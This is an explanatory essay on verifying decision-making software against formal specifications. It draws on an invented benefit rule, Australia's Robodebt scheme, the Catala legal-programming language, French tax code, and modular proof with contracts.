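# Verifying software against formal specifications to hold automated decision systems accountable

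## What it means to verify a program that makes decisions

Software verification means proving mathematically that a program has certain properties. Engineers use it mainly where faults are dangerous or expensive, as in aircraft control. Computer scientists and lawyers have also proposed it for programs that make decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, how much welfare to pay, which taxpayers to audit, or whether to grant a visa. An automated decision system is the software that makes or largely determines such decisions, together with the people and data around it. Its decision rule turns the facts of a case into an outcome.

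Someone who loses a benefit may want to know whether the agency applied the stated rule to her. In Australia, 964 people recently had their income support cancelled without the individual consideration the law required. Until April 2022, officials had to reduce or cancel the income support of job seekers who persistently missed their obligations without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then made this discretionary, so officials had to consider each person's circumstances before cancelling. The computer system went on cancelling payments automatically until July 2024, so a job seeker who read the statute would not have learned how the system was deciding cases. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that these cancellations were unlawful and that the two agencies' own quality assurance had missed them.

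*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017), a law review article by computer scientists and lawyers, calls the missing property procedural regularity. This property requires the decision-maker to decide every case by the same rule, and to fix that rule before knowing the cases. This is a modest requirement, since a bad rule can also meet it.

### A small benefit

An invented benefit makes the problem concrete. For a fortnight in which the claimant earned x dollars, the agency owes

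pay(x) = max(0, 500 − max(0, x − 200)/2)

where max picks the larger of two numbers. The first 200 dollars of income do not count. Every dollar above that takes 50 cents off a full payment of 500 dollars, and nothing is left once income reaches 1,200. So pay(0) = 500, pay(1000) = 100 and pay(2000) = 0. The program adds up pay(x) over all the fortnights claimed; a claimant with those three incomes in three successive fortnights should get 600 dollars.

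### Reading the code, or testing it from outside

Publishing the agency's source code helps a good deal when the rule is this short. A claimant who earned 1,000 dollars can work out that the agency owes her 100, and complain if it pays only 80. With longer programs, reading the code becomes unreliable even for experts. Kroll and colleagues cite Heartbleed, a security flaw in openly published internet software. Anyone could read the code, yet the flaw went unnoticed for two years, and the best commercial tools for finding that class of error missed it too.

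A program's code is not enough to determine what the program does, because its behaviour may depend on the clock, which files are present, or the version of other software it calls. Publishing the code also does not show that the agency ran it on a particular case. Logs of what the program did are weak evidence, because they are ordinary files that an operator can rewrite. The problem is worse for lotteries, because an operator can rerun a fair draw until the preferred names come up, without changing the code.

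Agencies also sometimes have good reasons to withhold information. If a tax authority publishes the warning signs it looks for, evaders learn to avoid them, and the inputs to a decision often include private financial information. If a program has learned its rule from data, the source code may show only the learning method. If oversight consists of individuals checking their own results, it will miss departures from the rule that favour the person checking.

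An auditor can also treat the system as a black box, submitting cases and comparing the outcomes without examining the code. Researchers have long done this without computers. In one well-known study, testers bargained for cars using the same strategy, and dealers offered women and minorities worse prices than white men. Such audits can reveal a pattern but give little evidence of its cause. If two nearly identical applicants get different results, the programmer may have written a special exception, the applicants may fall on either side of a legitimate boundary, or the rule may be very sensitive to small changes. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016), in *Accountable Algorithms*, a short conference statement with the same title as the later article, give the example of a credit application that contains the applicant's gender. The law forbids the lender to use it, but nobody can tell from inputs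 and outputs alone whether it affected an individual decision. They also mention carmakers' software that recognised an emissions test and changed the car's behaviour to pass it.

Disclosure and auditing are still useful, and Kroll and colleagues want to keep both. But they object that both methods are applied to a system as it already exists, and they would rather have designers build the program so that it comes with evidence. The manufacturer's word is a poor substitute for that evidence. Officials approved one radiation therapy machine based on its manufacturer's claims, and a subtle software bug then led to six accidents and three deaths.

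### Four ways to make a program checkable

The article lists four techniques that programmers use to make their code easier to evaluate.

- Divide the code into modules, parts with a stated interface that people can evaluate separately and then combine. In the benefit program one module computes pay(x) for a single fortnight and another adds up the fortnights.
- Test the modules singly, in groups and as a complete system, and repeat the tests whenever the code changes. The last level matters more than one might expect. In *GameEngineBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents write code for a networked game engine, 493 submissions passed every test short of a full run of the system, and 209 of those then failed at least one full-run test. A benefit calculator has far fewer interacting parts than a networked game, so the rate will not carry over.
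- Write assertions into the code. Hoare (2003), in *Assertions*, describes these as formulas placed where they should always be true when the program reaches them. If one turns out false, the program stops with an error message. "The payment is between 0 and 500 dollars" would be a sensible one here.
- Write a detailed specification of the program's behaviour and supply a proof, which a machine can check, that the code satisfies it.

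Kroll and colleagues consider proof the most helpful approach "when feasible", because it establishes beforehand that an error cannot occur, whereas an assertion catches the error only as it happens, while the program is handling someone's claim. Feasibility was a serious limit in 2017, when they described complete verification as expensive and largely confined to specialists.

A specification is a precise statement of what a program must do, and it is formal when written in a language with exact mathematical meaning. The specification for the single-fortnight module could be that, for every income x ≥ 0, the output equals max(0, 500 − max(0, x − 200)/2). An invariant is a statement that is true throughout a program's run, or at a particular point in it, whatever the input. One invariant of the adding module is that, after k fortnights, the running total equals the sum of pay(x) over those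 k fortnights. Kroll and colleagues treat a specification as the set of invariants that a program should have. A machine-checked proof is a fully detailed argument that the code meets the specification, in which another program has checked every step.

Such a proof always relies on a trusted base, which is everything that is not itself proved but must be correct for the proof to apply to the running system. The trusted base usually includes the hardware and the core of the proof checker, and often the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions. It can also include other software on the same computer that could alter what the program does.

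Verification compares a program with its specification, but the specification may itself be unlawful or out of date. If the Australian agencies had proved their system correct against the old statute, the proof would have stayed valid after Parliament changed the law. The claimant also needs evidence that the verified program decided her case. Kroll and colleagues use two cryptographic tools to provide it. Commitments bind an agency to a hidden file, and zero-knowledge proofs show that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data.

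### An error at 200 dollars

Suppose a programmer writes the benefit rule as three cases:

```
if x < 200:                      return 500
else if x > 200 and x < 1200:    return 500 - (x - 200)/2
else:                            return 0
```

The agency tests it with the three incomes worked out above. All three tests pass.

| Income x | Rule | Program | In the test set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | yes |
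| 200 | 500 | 0 | no |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | yes |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0 | yes |

A claimant who earned exactly 200 dollars meets neither of the first two conditions, so the program reaches the last line and pays nothing. The tests ran every line and took every branch, so a tool that measures this kind of coverage would report 100 percent. The assertion suggested earlier would also pass, because zero is between 0 and 500. A better invariant, that a claimant who earns more should never receive a larger benefit, would have exposed the fault, because someone who earned 200 dollars gets nothing and someone who earned 201 gets 499.50.

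Experienced testers know to try the thresholds, and *DSpec2Test* (2026) describes a tool that does this automatically from a specification in Dafny, a programming language with built-in support for formal specifications. The tool divides the possible inputs into classes, then sets one variable at a time to the edges of its class, where off-by-one errors tend to occur. Without such guidance, AI models that write tests check boundaries inconsistently. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026), model-written tests covered only about 24 percent of the negative boundary values the researchers looked for and 39 percent of the empty ones. The tester could not read those values directly from the source code. The number 200 does appear in the code, so a model might well have caught this bug.

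Threshold tests would still miss a fault elsewhere, such as a stray line that pays nothing to anyone with an income of exactly 737 dollars. For a single fortnight, if incomes are whole dollars from 0 to 2,000, a computer can quickly test all 2,001 of them. Testing every one of a finite set of inputs amounts to a proof, as Hillel Wayne notes in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*. But the whole program takes a list of fortnights, and a year of 26 fortnights gives 2,001 to the power 26 possible claims, or roughly 7 × 10^85. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had numbers like this in mind when he wrote, in *Structured programming*, that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. He concluded that a proof of correctness should depend only on the program text.

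For the single-fortnight module such a proof is short. Correct the first condition to x ≤ 200 and take the three branches in turn.

1. If x ≤ 200, then max(0, x − 200) is 0, and the rule gives 500, as the program does.
2. If x lies strictly between 200 and 1,200, then (x − 200)/2 lies between 0 and 500, so neither max changes anything and the rule gives 500 − (x − 200)/2.
3. If x ≥ 1,200, then (x − 200)/2 is at least 500, and the rule gives 0.

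Every income falls under one of these cases, including fractions of a dollar and incomes in the billions, so the argument covers them all without running the program. The same argument fails for the faulty version in the third branch. The program reaches that branch when x = 200 as well as when x ≥ 1,200, and for x = 200 the argument would require 500 to equal 0.

Given all this, the success of ordinary tested software is a little surprising. In *Retrospective*, looking back on four decades of work on program proofs, Hoare (2009) admitted he had overlooked one reason for it: tests succeed because they "test the programmer, not the program". That is a fair argument for testing as a way to run a software team, but it does not help the claimant with 200 dollars.

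### What Rice's theorem rules out

Proof is much stronger than testing, but no tool can correctly determine, for every program and every specification, whether the program satisfies the specification. Rice (1953) proved the general result in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*. In today's terms, if a property concerns what programs compute rather than how their text looks, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property.

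No checker can decide, for every program, whether it computes the benefit rule pay(x). Suppose one could. For any program A and input i, we could build a program T that first runs A on i, discards the result, and then returns pay(x). If A eventually stops on i, T computes the benefit correctly. If A runs forever, T never returns a result. We could therefore use the checker on T to find out whether A stops on i. But Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can answer that question, known as the halting problem, for all programs and inputs, so the checker cannot exist.

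Rice's theorem rules out only a method that always gives a correct answer for every program. It is still possible to prove something about a particular program, as the three-branch argument above does. Rice himself remarked in 1953 that there will of course be "special methods for particular functions". It is also possible to build a tool that sometimes gives up without an answer, or to design a language so restricted that every program in it is easy to analyse. Another option is to require that a program come with a proof, since checking a finished proof is a mechanical job that always ends.

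People sometimes prove properties of existing code that nobody designed for the purpose, so Kroll and colleagues overstate the case when they write that observers can never be certain of a property unless the designers built the system to guarantee it. Their own definition of verification includes the analysis of existing code. The theorem does support their practical advice. An overseer who must accept any program has no method that is sure to work, but one who can set conditions in advance can require a form that makes proof manageable. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply the same reasoning to AI models: no procedure can decide for an arbitrary model whether its outputs meet a given standard, but developers can assemble models from operations that they have already proved to meet it.

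*User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification* (2019) explains that no prover can be fully automatic for all programs, so the person writing the proof has to help, typically by supplying an invariant for each loop whose number of repetitions is not fixed in advance. It adds that non-experts find these invariants hard to write. The single-fortnight module has no loop and needs no invariant, but the adding module needs one because one claimant may ask for two fortnights and another for twenty-six.

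## Turning a written rule into a specification

The previous section gave the benefit rule as a formula, but most rules reach an agency as prose. Someone has to turn that prose into a specification before anyone can prove anything about a program. Suppose the invented statute had read: "The agency pays 500 dollars a fortnight, less half of any income above 200 dollars. A claimant under 18 receives half." Two careful programmers could still write different programs from this text, even though few statutes are as clear.

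| Open point | Case | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does income mean pay before or after tax? | An adult earns 1,000 and takes home 800 | 100 | 200 |
| Does a minor get half of the 500, or half of the final payment? | A claimant aged 17 earns 600 | 50 | 150 |
| Do half-cents round down or up? | An adult earns 201.01 | 499.49 | 499.50 |
| The 200 rises to 300 in the middle of a fortnight. Which figure applies? | An adult earns 600 | 300 | 350 |
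| What does a blank income field mean? | An adult leaves it empty | 500 | No decision until she answers |

The program needs an answer to all five questions. If nobody asks them, the programmer will answer them by accident.

It helps to settle the rule's terms first, including which records the figures come from, and then the units and the period. The agency can then settle the order of the exceptions, the rounding, the dates on which each version of the rule applies, and how to treat missing data. For each point, it should record the question, the answer, the legal authority for the answer and the official who decided. It should also keep one worked case that would come out differently under the rejected reading, to use later as a test.

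In *Catala*, Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) coded section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code, which exempts profit on the sale of a home if the seller owned it and lived in it for two of the previous five years. They wrote "2 years" as 730 days because a tax regulation fixes the year at 365 days for this purpose. Two calendar years that include a leap day last 731 days, so a seller can qualify one day early. The researchers also had to decide whether the periods of ownership and residence must overlap (they need not).

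A specification can miss provisions that an amendment places outside the main text of a rule. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, coded the Korean rule on which companies count as small or medium-sized and compared the results with 10,901 yearly disclosures by listed companies. A 2014 amendment let companies that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018. This provision is in the decree's addenda, and the main text of the statute does not mention it. Agreement with the disclosures was 83 to 86 percent without the provision and 89 to 90 percent with it.

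### Catala

Merigoux and his co-authors designed Catala, a programming language for statutes that describe a calculation, such as tax and benefit law. The programmer copies the legal text into the file and writes the code for each paragraph directly beneath it. A reader can then check the code against the text, and when Parliament amends a paragraph, the programmer knows which code to revisit.

Statutes tend to state a general rule first and the exceptions later, sometimes many pages later. Ordinary programming languages usually want the special cases first. Catala keeps the statute's order by building on default logic, a form of reasoning in which a general conclusion holds unless an exception defeats it. Here is the adult benefit with two invented exceptions, in a simplified version of Catala's notation:

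```
Article 1. The agency pays 500 dollars, less half of any income above 200.
    definition benefit equals max(0, 500 - max(0, income - 200)/2)

Article 2. A prisoner receives nothing.
    exception definition benefit under condition in_prison
    consequence equals 0

Article 3. A hospital patient receives 300 dollars, whatever the income.
    exception definition benefit under condition in_hospital
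    consequence equals 300
```

The compiler gathers everything that defines one quantity into a single expression, ⟨e₁, …, eₙ | c :– v⟩, where e₁, …, eₙ are the exceptions, c is the condition for the general rule, and v is the value that rule gives.

1. Evaluate every exception.
2. If exactly one applies, use its value.
3. If two or more apply, stop and report a conflict.
4. If none applies and c is true, use v. If c is false, the quantity has no value.

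A claimant who earns 1,000 dollars and is neither in prison nor in hospital gets 100 dollars. A prisoner in hospital meets both exceptions, so the Catala program stops. In a chain of "if" and "else" statements, she would have received either nothing or 300 dollars, depending on which exception the programmer put first. The team then has to ask a lawyer, and can mark one article as an exception to the other. However, the compiler does not find this conflict in advance, so it appears only when someone runs a case that triggers it.

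Catala also deliberately leaves out general recursion, and its compiler rejects circular definitions, so it is one of the restricted languages to which Rice's theorem does not apply. The designers used the proof assistant F* to prove that the central translation step, which removes the default logic, preserves a program's meaning. While working on the proof, they found that the theorem they had first tried to prove was false, and they replaced it. The proof covers a simplified core of the language, which they compared with the working compiler by eye.

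Catala's designers interviewed lawyers and programmers inside a French administration to learn how such software is normally written. The lawyers turn the statute into a detailed description in ordinary language, and the programmers code from that description, often without reading the statute. Because the description is ambiguous, the programmers spend hours on the telephone with the lawyers. The Catala method has a lawyer and a programmer work together at one screen from the start. The programmer writes the code while the lawyer reads it and raises objections. The work is slow. Four two-hour sessions covered about 15 percent of section 121, although that part contains the section's most important exceptions.

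Merigoux and colleagues tested whether lawyers can read the code by showing part of the section 121 program to 18 French law students who had never programmed. They had planted an error in it by reversing a comparison sign. After some reading and a 15-minute question session, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law says, but only two of the seven had spotted the error. The designers call this result very encouraging for a two-hour introduction, but five students were ready to certify a program that was wrong. A lawyer's signature is therefore weak evidence that the code matches the law unless she has also worked through cases.

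### What the French projects found

The first large test of Catala was the French family benefits, which are set out in 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders. The program came to about 1,500 lines, including the text of the law. The Catala team compared it with the official online simulator on their test cases and found no difference. But the simulator had no option for a child in the custody of social services, so the team read its source code, which was public as part of the OpenFisca project. Having just worked through the same articles, they noticed that the code applied an income cap to one-child families in overseas territories, whom the law exempts. The test cases had missed this error, and OpenFisca's developers corrected it once they heard of it.

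The program for housing benefits is much larger. *CUTECat* (2024) describes it as the largest Catala program at that time, with 19,655 lines for a version restricted to tenants in mainland France with fewer than ten children. Housing benefits also raised a problem with dates. One month after 31 January could be the last day of February or 1 March, and a claimant's entitlement may depend on which. *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (2024) explains that Catala by default stops with an error whenever a date needs rounding. The programmer can choose a rounding rule instead, but should justify it with a legal reference or interpretation. The team repaired the housing code this way.

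Cristal, the official software for calculating housing benefits, was closed to researchers, so *Rules, Computation and Politics. Scrutinizing Unnoticed Programming Choices in French Housing Benefits* relies on its own reconstruction of the calculation and on interviews with the ministry staff who write the law. It found that developers had made small, unnoticed choices that made the rule less precise, simplified it, or hid parts of it. It also found that nobody in the administration had an overview of this whole area of law, and that officials regarded errors in the published legal texts as normal.

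Income tax posed the opposite problem, because the program already existed but hardly anyone could say exactly what it computed. The French tax administration, the DGFiP, wrote it in M, an in-house language dating from 1990. The 2018 version had 92,000 lines of M, mostly public, and 35,000 lines of C, which the DGFiP kept secret for fear of security flaws. The M code remained unreadable even after it was published. *Catala* (2022), an article in the bulletin of the French computing society, reproduces 17 lines of it and says that finding the matching article of law is impossible.

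In *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (2020), Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko worked out what M programs mean and built a new compiler for them, Mlang. Understanding the language took more than a year. At first they entered cases by hand into the public tax simulator, and later the DGFiP let them read the old compiler in its offices.

Blank boxes on the tax form have their own rules. A blank plus 3 is 3, but a blank times 3 is still blank, and an "if" whose condition is blank gives a blank result. Suppose a tax break depends on whether the number of children is greater than 2. If a taxpayer left that box empty, the tax break would come out blank, even though the rule gives everybody a minimum amount. M programmers therefore write "number of children + 0", which turns the blank into a zero. The program also rounds differently from the usual rule. For positive amounts, it adds 0.50005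 and drops the fraction, so 10.49996 becomes 11 instead of 10.

Mlang reproduced the expected result in all 476 usable test cases, which the DGFiP's lawyers had written by hand over the years. This is good evidence that Mlang computes the same tax as the old system, but weaker evidence that either one follows the tax code, because the cases covered a limited variety of households and the DGFiP had no tool for generating new ones.

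By 2020 the DGFiP had formally approved the start of a transition to Mlang, and the researchers expected it to process every French tax return within a few years. Code.gouv.fr's *Mlang* lists the public copy of the compiler that the administration now keeps, but does not show whether this year's tax bills depend on it. Catala has not got as far. Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (2026) mentions two proofs of concept, one with the DGFiP and one with the family-benefits fund. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Denmark has required new legislation to be ready for digital use since 2018, and the Australian state of New South Wales turned its 2020 community gaming regulation into code.

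### Language models as translators

Translating 15 percent of one section can take a lawyer and a programmer eight hours, which makes it appealing to use a language model instead. The best recent results are for tax forms. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had models translate 26 US tax forms and their official instructions into code, with a separate function for each box. The result was more than 10,000 lines of Lean, used here as an ordinary programming language. They let each model correct its code against one set of completed returns, then tested the code on returns that accountants had written independently. The table gives the percentage of those returns that each model's program got entirely right.

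| Model | Single translation | After general debugging | After box-by-box repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52.5 | 95 | 85 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55 | 92.5 | 72.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 62.5 | 95 | 85 |
| GPT-5.5 (medium) | 17.5 | 37.5 | 95 |

Translating the rules into a program once and then running it worked much better than asking a model to fill in each return. GPT-6 got only 66 percent of returns right when it filled them in directly, even with web search. The benefit of the researchers' proposed box-by-box repair is less clear, because three of the five models did better with general debugging.

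These numbers are impressive, but forms are the easy part of the problem because the tax authority's lawyers have already read the statute, chosen an interpretation and written it out as instructions for ordinary taxpayers. Even so, the published sample of generated code contains a questionable choice. The deduction for state and local taxes shrinks once a taxpayer's modified adjusted gross income passes 500,000 dollars. The code uses plain adjusted gross income instead, and a comment marks the two as roughly equal. They are equal for most people, but someone with untaxed foreign earnings could get the wrong deduction, and test returns will reveal the error only if they include such a person.

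There is less evidence for statutes. *Closing the Loop* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4.1, by now an old model, translated French tax law into Catala. The compiler could read 88.8 percent of the output, but code can be syntactically valid without matching the law. Bae had four language models write the Korean company rule from different selections of the legal texts. In the comparison planned in advance, no way of selecting the texts did better across all four models. For three of the models, supplying the right provisions helped less when Bae scored the rules against the companies' disclosures than against his own version of the rule. Part of that gap follows from how he set up the comparison, but a researcher who grades a model against his own reading of a law is also partly measuring whether the model shares that reading.

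### A correct proof of the wrong rule

Suppose a woman is out of work for half a year, earning nothing for 13 fortnights and claiming 500 dollars in each. She then finds a job, earns 2,000 dollars in each of the next 13 fortnights, and claims nothing. The agency owed her 13 × 500 = 6,500 dollars and paid her exactly that amount.

Now suppose the agency checks her claims against her annual earnings of 26,000 dollars. It divides by 26, treats her as having earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, and computes pay(1000) = 100. For the 13 fortnights she claimed, that makes 1,300 dollars. The agency demands that she repay the other 5,200 dollars, although she owes none of it.

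A programmer could prove this program correct against a specification that defines the entitlement as n × pay(Y/26), for annual income Y and n claimed fortnights. The program computes this formula directly, so the proof takes a few lines and any proof checker will accept it. The error is in the specification, which uses a year's income where the statute refers to a fortnight's.

Tests could easily miss it too, if the tester picked only typical part-time workers. Someone who claims in all 26 fortnights and earns 400 dollars in half of them and 1,000 in the others would receive 13 × 400 + 13 × 100 = 6,500 dollars under the fortnightly rule. Averaging gives 26 × pay(700) = 26 × 250, which is also 6,500. The two methods agree for anyone who claims all year and always earns between 200 and 1,200 dollars a fortnight, because the payment falls in a straight line as income rises over that range.

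From 2015, under the scheme known as Robodebt, the Australian government compared the annual earnings that employers had reported to the tax office with the earnings that benefit recipients had declared each fortnight. If the figures differed and the recipient did not explain the difference, the system spread the annual amount evenly over the fortnights, recalculated the benefit and raised a debt. Recipients often had to find payslips from years earlier to show that they owed nothing. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that it could not lawfully base a debt on averaging alone. When the court approved a class-action settlement in 2021, it said the government had unlawfully raised debts of about 1.76 billion Australian dollars against some 433,000 people. The government had collected about 751 million of this.

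In its 2023 report, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It also found that the scheme had cost about 565 million dollars more than it saved. Lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that income averaging did not fit the legislation, but the proposal to Cabinet omitted this advice.

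A written specification protects claimants only if someone outside the agency can read it and has the power to act on it. Here, a formal specification would have put Y/26 next to a statutory provision about fortnightly income, and a lawyer reading the two together would probably have objected. But the department's lawyers did object, and officials went ahead anyway. The people who received the debts could not see the lawyers' advice.

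### Open texture and discretion

A more general objection to putting law into code is that law has what legal philosophers call an "open texture": general words have clear cases and borderline cases, and no drafter can settle all the borderline ones in advance. Legislatures often leave a term open on purpose. The Australian rule about job seekers who miss their obligations without a "reasonable excuse" depends on an official's judgement of one person's circumstances. A program, however, must return a definite answer for every input. If someone codes "reasonable excuse" as a list of accepted reasons, the discretion that Parliament gave to officials passes to whoever writes the list, who may be a contractor with no legal training.

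The evidence supports much of this objection. The housing-benefit developers made choices of this kind, and nobody noticed. Bae also examined German rules that let a hospital perform certain operations only if it forecasts that it will reach a minimum number of them. Insurers can reject the forecast if they have "justified substantial doubts". Over the four years of decisions he studied, the share of hospital sites with case numbers below the minimum that were still entitled to perform the operations rose from 34 to 64 percent. No fixed formula could have captured that standard, because its application was changing.

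One reply is that programmers make these choices anyway, and a written specification at least makes them visible. Kroll and colleagues expect that having to state a decision rule will prompt debate about the policy behind it. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) argues similarly that, in the work on French income tax, a clearer language for the rules also gives people a new way to understand and debate them.

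This reply is convincing for rounding, dates and the order of exceptions. The agency has to settle such points once for everybody, and a public answer is better than a hidden one. It fails for "reasonable excuse", where exposing a bad list to review still leaves a list where the law asks for judgement. There the better course is not to code the judgement at all. The program can take the official's finding as an input, and the specification can require that it never cancels a payment without one:

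cancelled(p) ⇒ an official recorded a finding about p before the cancellation

A programmer can prove that a system has this property, but the proof cannot show that the official gave the case any real thought. The Australian system that automatically cancelled job seekers' payments would not have satisfied the property.

Splitting the work this way has a drawback. The manual for Catala warns against automating the simple cases and leaving the complicated ones outside the system, because this confuses both claimants and caseworkers. It recommends automating a law exhaustively or using a different tool. That is sound advice for family benefits, but many statutes combine a calculation with a judgement, and an agency applying one of them needs both a program and a human decision.

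### Checking the specification itself

A proof cannot show that the specification matches the law, so people have to check that in other ways. Chechik, Kang and colleagues write in *Specification Engineering*, the report of a September 2025 seminar, that little is understood about what makes a specification correct or how to confirm that it reflects what its users intend. Three ways of checking are nevertheless practical.

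The simplest way to check a specification is to work through cases by hand. A lawyer invents a claimant, calculates the result from the statute alone, and only then looks at the specification's result, because a plausible number on the screen is easy to agree with. Software can help to choose the cases. *CUTECat* describes a tool that runs a Catala program on one set of facts and records the conditions that determined its path. The tool then uses an SMT solver, a program that decides automatically whether a logical formula can be satisfied, to look for facts that would lead down a different path. It could find the prisoner in hospital even if nobody had thought of her, but the lawyer would still have to decide what she should get.

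Another method is to derive consequences from the specification and ask whether the law's drafters would accept them. From the fortnightly rule one can prove that an extra dollar of income never reduces the benefit by more than 50 cents, so nobody ends up poorer by earning more. One can also prove that income in one fortnight has no effect on the entitlement for another. The averaging specification fails this second check. If the woman who was out of work from July to December earns another 26 dollars the following June, her average rises by one dollar, and her entitlement for July to December falls by 13 × 0.50 = 6.50 dollars. A lawyer can see that this is absurd without reading any code. Merigoux and colleagues planned to apply the method to the French income tax by searching for households that lose an excessive share of each extra euro they earn.

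The third method is to have two teams write the specification separately and compare the results. Every difference is either a mistake or a point that the law leaves open. Bae reviews earlier work in which legally trained people coding the Australian Copyright Act produced different versions unless they first agreed on the key terms. Agreeing first makes the versions more consistent, but it also hides the ambiguities that the comparison is meant to find, so it is probably better for the teams to write their versions first and discuss the terms afterwards. A solver can then find the inputs for which the two versions give different results, as other researchers have done with language models' versions of European Union provisions.

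Two teams can also misread a rule in the same way, so it helps to compare a specification with decisions that neither team made. A sentence in the Korean amendment left it unclear whether companies that kept their old status until 2018 could then claim a further three-year grace period. Bae thought they could not. The two readings gave different answers for 189 yearly disclosures, and the companies' own statements matched Bae's reading in 130 of them. That is decent support, but the companies had applied the other reading in the remaining 59.

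Past decisions show how people have applied a rule, which may not be how the law requires them to apply it. In 2018, an auditor who compared a specification based on income averaging with the debts Robodebt had raised would have found a close match, even though averaging was not a lawful basis for those debts.

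## Dividing a program into parts that can be checked separately

To prove that a large program meets its specification, programmers divide it into modules and prove each one separately. A single proof of the whole program is reasonable for a formula with three branches, but for something like the French housing-benefit program, which has nearly 20,000 lines, a change to any line could break the proof. How much work dividing the program saves depends on where they divide it.

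### Information hiding

The classic advice on dividing a program into parts comes from Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*. He compared two designs for a program that indexes lines of text, such as titles. The program forms every rotation of a title like "Tax law today" ("law today Tax", "today Tax law") and sorts all the rotations alphabetically, so that a reader can look up the title by any of its words.

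Most programmers would give each step its own module, so that one reads the titles, another rotates them, and others sort and print. These modules all work directly on the same stored text, so if the team later decides to store the characters differently, it has to change every module. In the design Parnas preferred, one module stores the text and the others can get at a character only by calling that module's functions, so a new storage format affects only that module. Parnas called this criterion information hiding. He advised designers to begin by listing the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and to build each module to hide one of them from the rest. He had used the design successfully in a class project. He also thought it was easier to understand, but admitted that this was a subjective judgement.

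The benefit program divides naturally into four modules: income intake, the fortnightly formula, the total, and the notice sent to the claimant. If all four read the claim file directly, this would be the step-by-step design that Parnas warned against. The agency should let only the intake module read the file, so that the other three don't have to change if the agency later switches from payslips to a data feed from employers.

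### Contracts

A module's contract consists of a precondition, which its caller must ensure, and a postcondition, which the module then guarantees. Westman and Nyberg (2018) describe how engineers extended contracts from software to the design of whole systems. Contracts are useful there because companies struggle to combine subsystems from many manufacturers, as Incer Romeo (2022) points out in *The Algebra of Contracts*.

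Here are contracts for the benefit program. A claim is complete when it has an income figure for every fortnight claimed.

| Module | Decision it hides | Precondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Where income figures come from and how the agency stores them | The claim is complete and includes fortnight k | The result is the claimant's income in dollars for fortnight k, and is at least 0 |
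| Formula | How the program calculates one payment | x is the income in dollars for one fortnight, and x ≥ 0 | The result is pay(x) |
| Total | How the program goes through the fortnights | The claim is complete | The result is the sum of pay(x) over the fortnights claimed |
| Notice | Wording and layout | t is the total for this claim | The letter states t, and lists the income and payment for each fortnight |

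In Dafny, programmers write preconditions after the word "requires" and postconditions after "ensures", as *AxDafny* (2026) explains, and an SMT solver helps to check that the code satisfies them. The formula's contract would look like this:

```
method Benefit(x: real) returns (b: real)
  requires x >= 0.0
  ensures  b == pay(x)
```

The words "for one fortnight" have disappeared, because in this code x is only a number. That will matter later.

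The agency wants proof that, for every complete claim, the letter states the sum of pay(x) over the fortnights claimed.

1. The total module asks the intake module for the income in fortnight k. The claim is complete, so the intake module's precondition holds.
2. The intake module returns the income x for that fortnight, and x is at least 0. This is what the formula's precondition requires.
3. The formula module returns pay(x).
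4. The total module adds pay(x) to its running total. After k fortnights the running total is therefore the sum of the first k payments, and after the last fortnight it is the sum of them all.
5. That sum satisfies the notice module's precondition, so the letter states it.

The argument looks inside the total module, whose loop it has to follow, but for the other three it uses only their contracts. Now suppose a programmer replaces the formula's three branches with a single line:

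```
return min(500, max(0, 600 - x/2))
```

She has to prove that the new line meets the formula's contract. If x ≤ 200, then 600 − x/2 is at least 500, and the result is 500. If x lies between 200 and 1,200, the result is 600 − x/2, which equals 500 − (x − 200)/2. If x ≥ 1,200, the result is 0. None of the five steps above refers to the branches, so they remain valid without being rechecked.

A change in the law is different because it changes the contract. If Parliament raises the income allowance from 200 to 300 dollars, the definition of pay(x) changes, and the formula needs new code and a new proof. The five steps remain valid because they use only the name pay, not its definition. However, a proof that a claim for n fortnights never costs more than 500n dollars would depend on the definition. It would still hold with the new allowance, but it would fail if Parliament raised the full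 payment to 520 dollars.

*VERDICT* (2026) describes a system that automates this bookkeeping by assigning one AI agent to each function in a program. The agent reads the function's code and the published contracts of the functions it calls, uses them to prove the function correct, and publishes a contract for its callers. When a contract changes, the agents that rely on it recheck only the affected parts of their proofs. An agent can also ask another for a stronger contract, which the other should provide if it can prove the extra property.

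Contracts can be too weak or too detailed. If the formula's postcondition required only a result between 0 and 500, the faulty program that paid nothing at exactly 200 dollars would satisfy it, and step 4 would fail because nobody could say what the module had added. A contract that is too detailed restricts the programmer unnecessarily. Parnas found this mistake in his own design, which specified the order in which the rotation module must list its rotations. The rest of the program could have worked without that requirement, and it ruled out a version that produced the rotations already sorted.

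### Modules that depend on each other

In the benefit program, the total module relies on the formula, but not the reverse. Assume-guarantee reasoning means proving a property of a module under an assumption about its surroundings, and then proving the assumption separately. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) sets out the simplest rule. Suppose module M₁ has property P whenever its surroundings satisfy an assumption A, and module M₂ satisfies A whatever its surroundings do. Then M₁ and M₂ running together have property P. The rule is sound because M₂ always satisfies A, which is all that M₁ needs. It saves work only if A is much simpler than M₂, and finding such an assumption by hand is hard.

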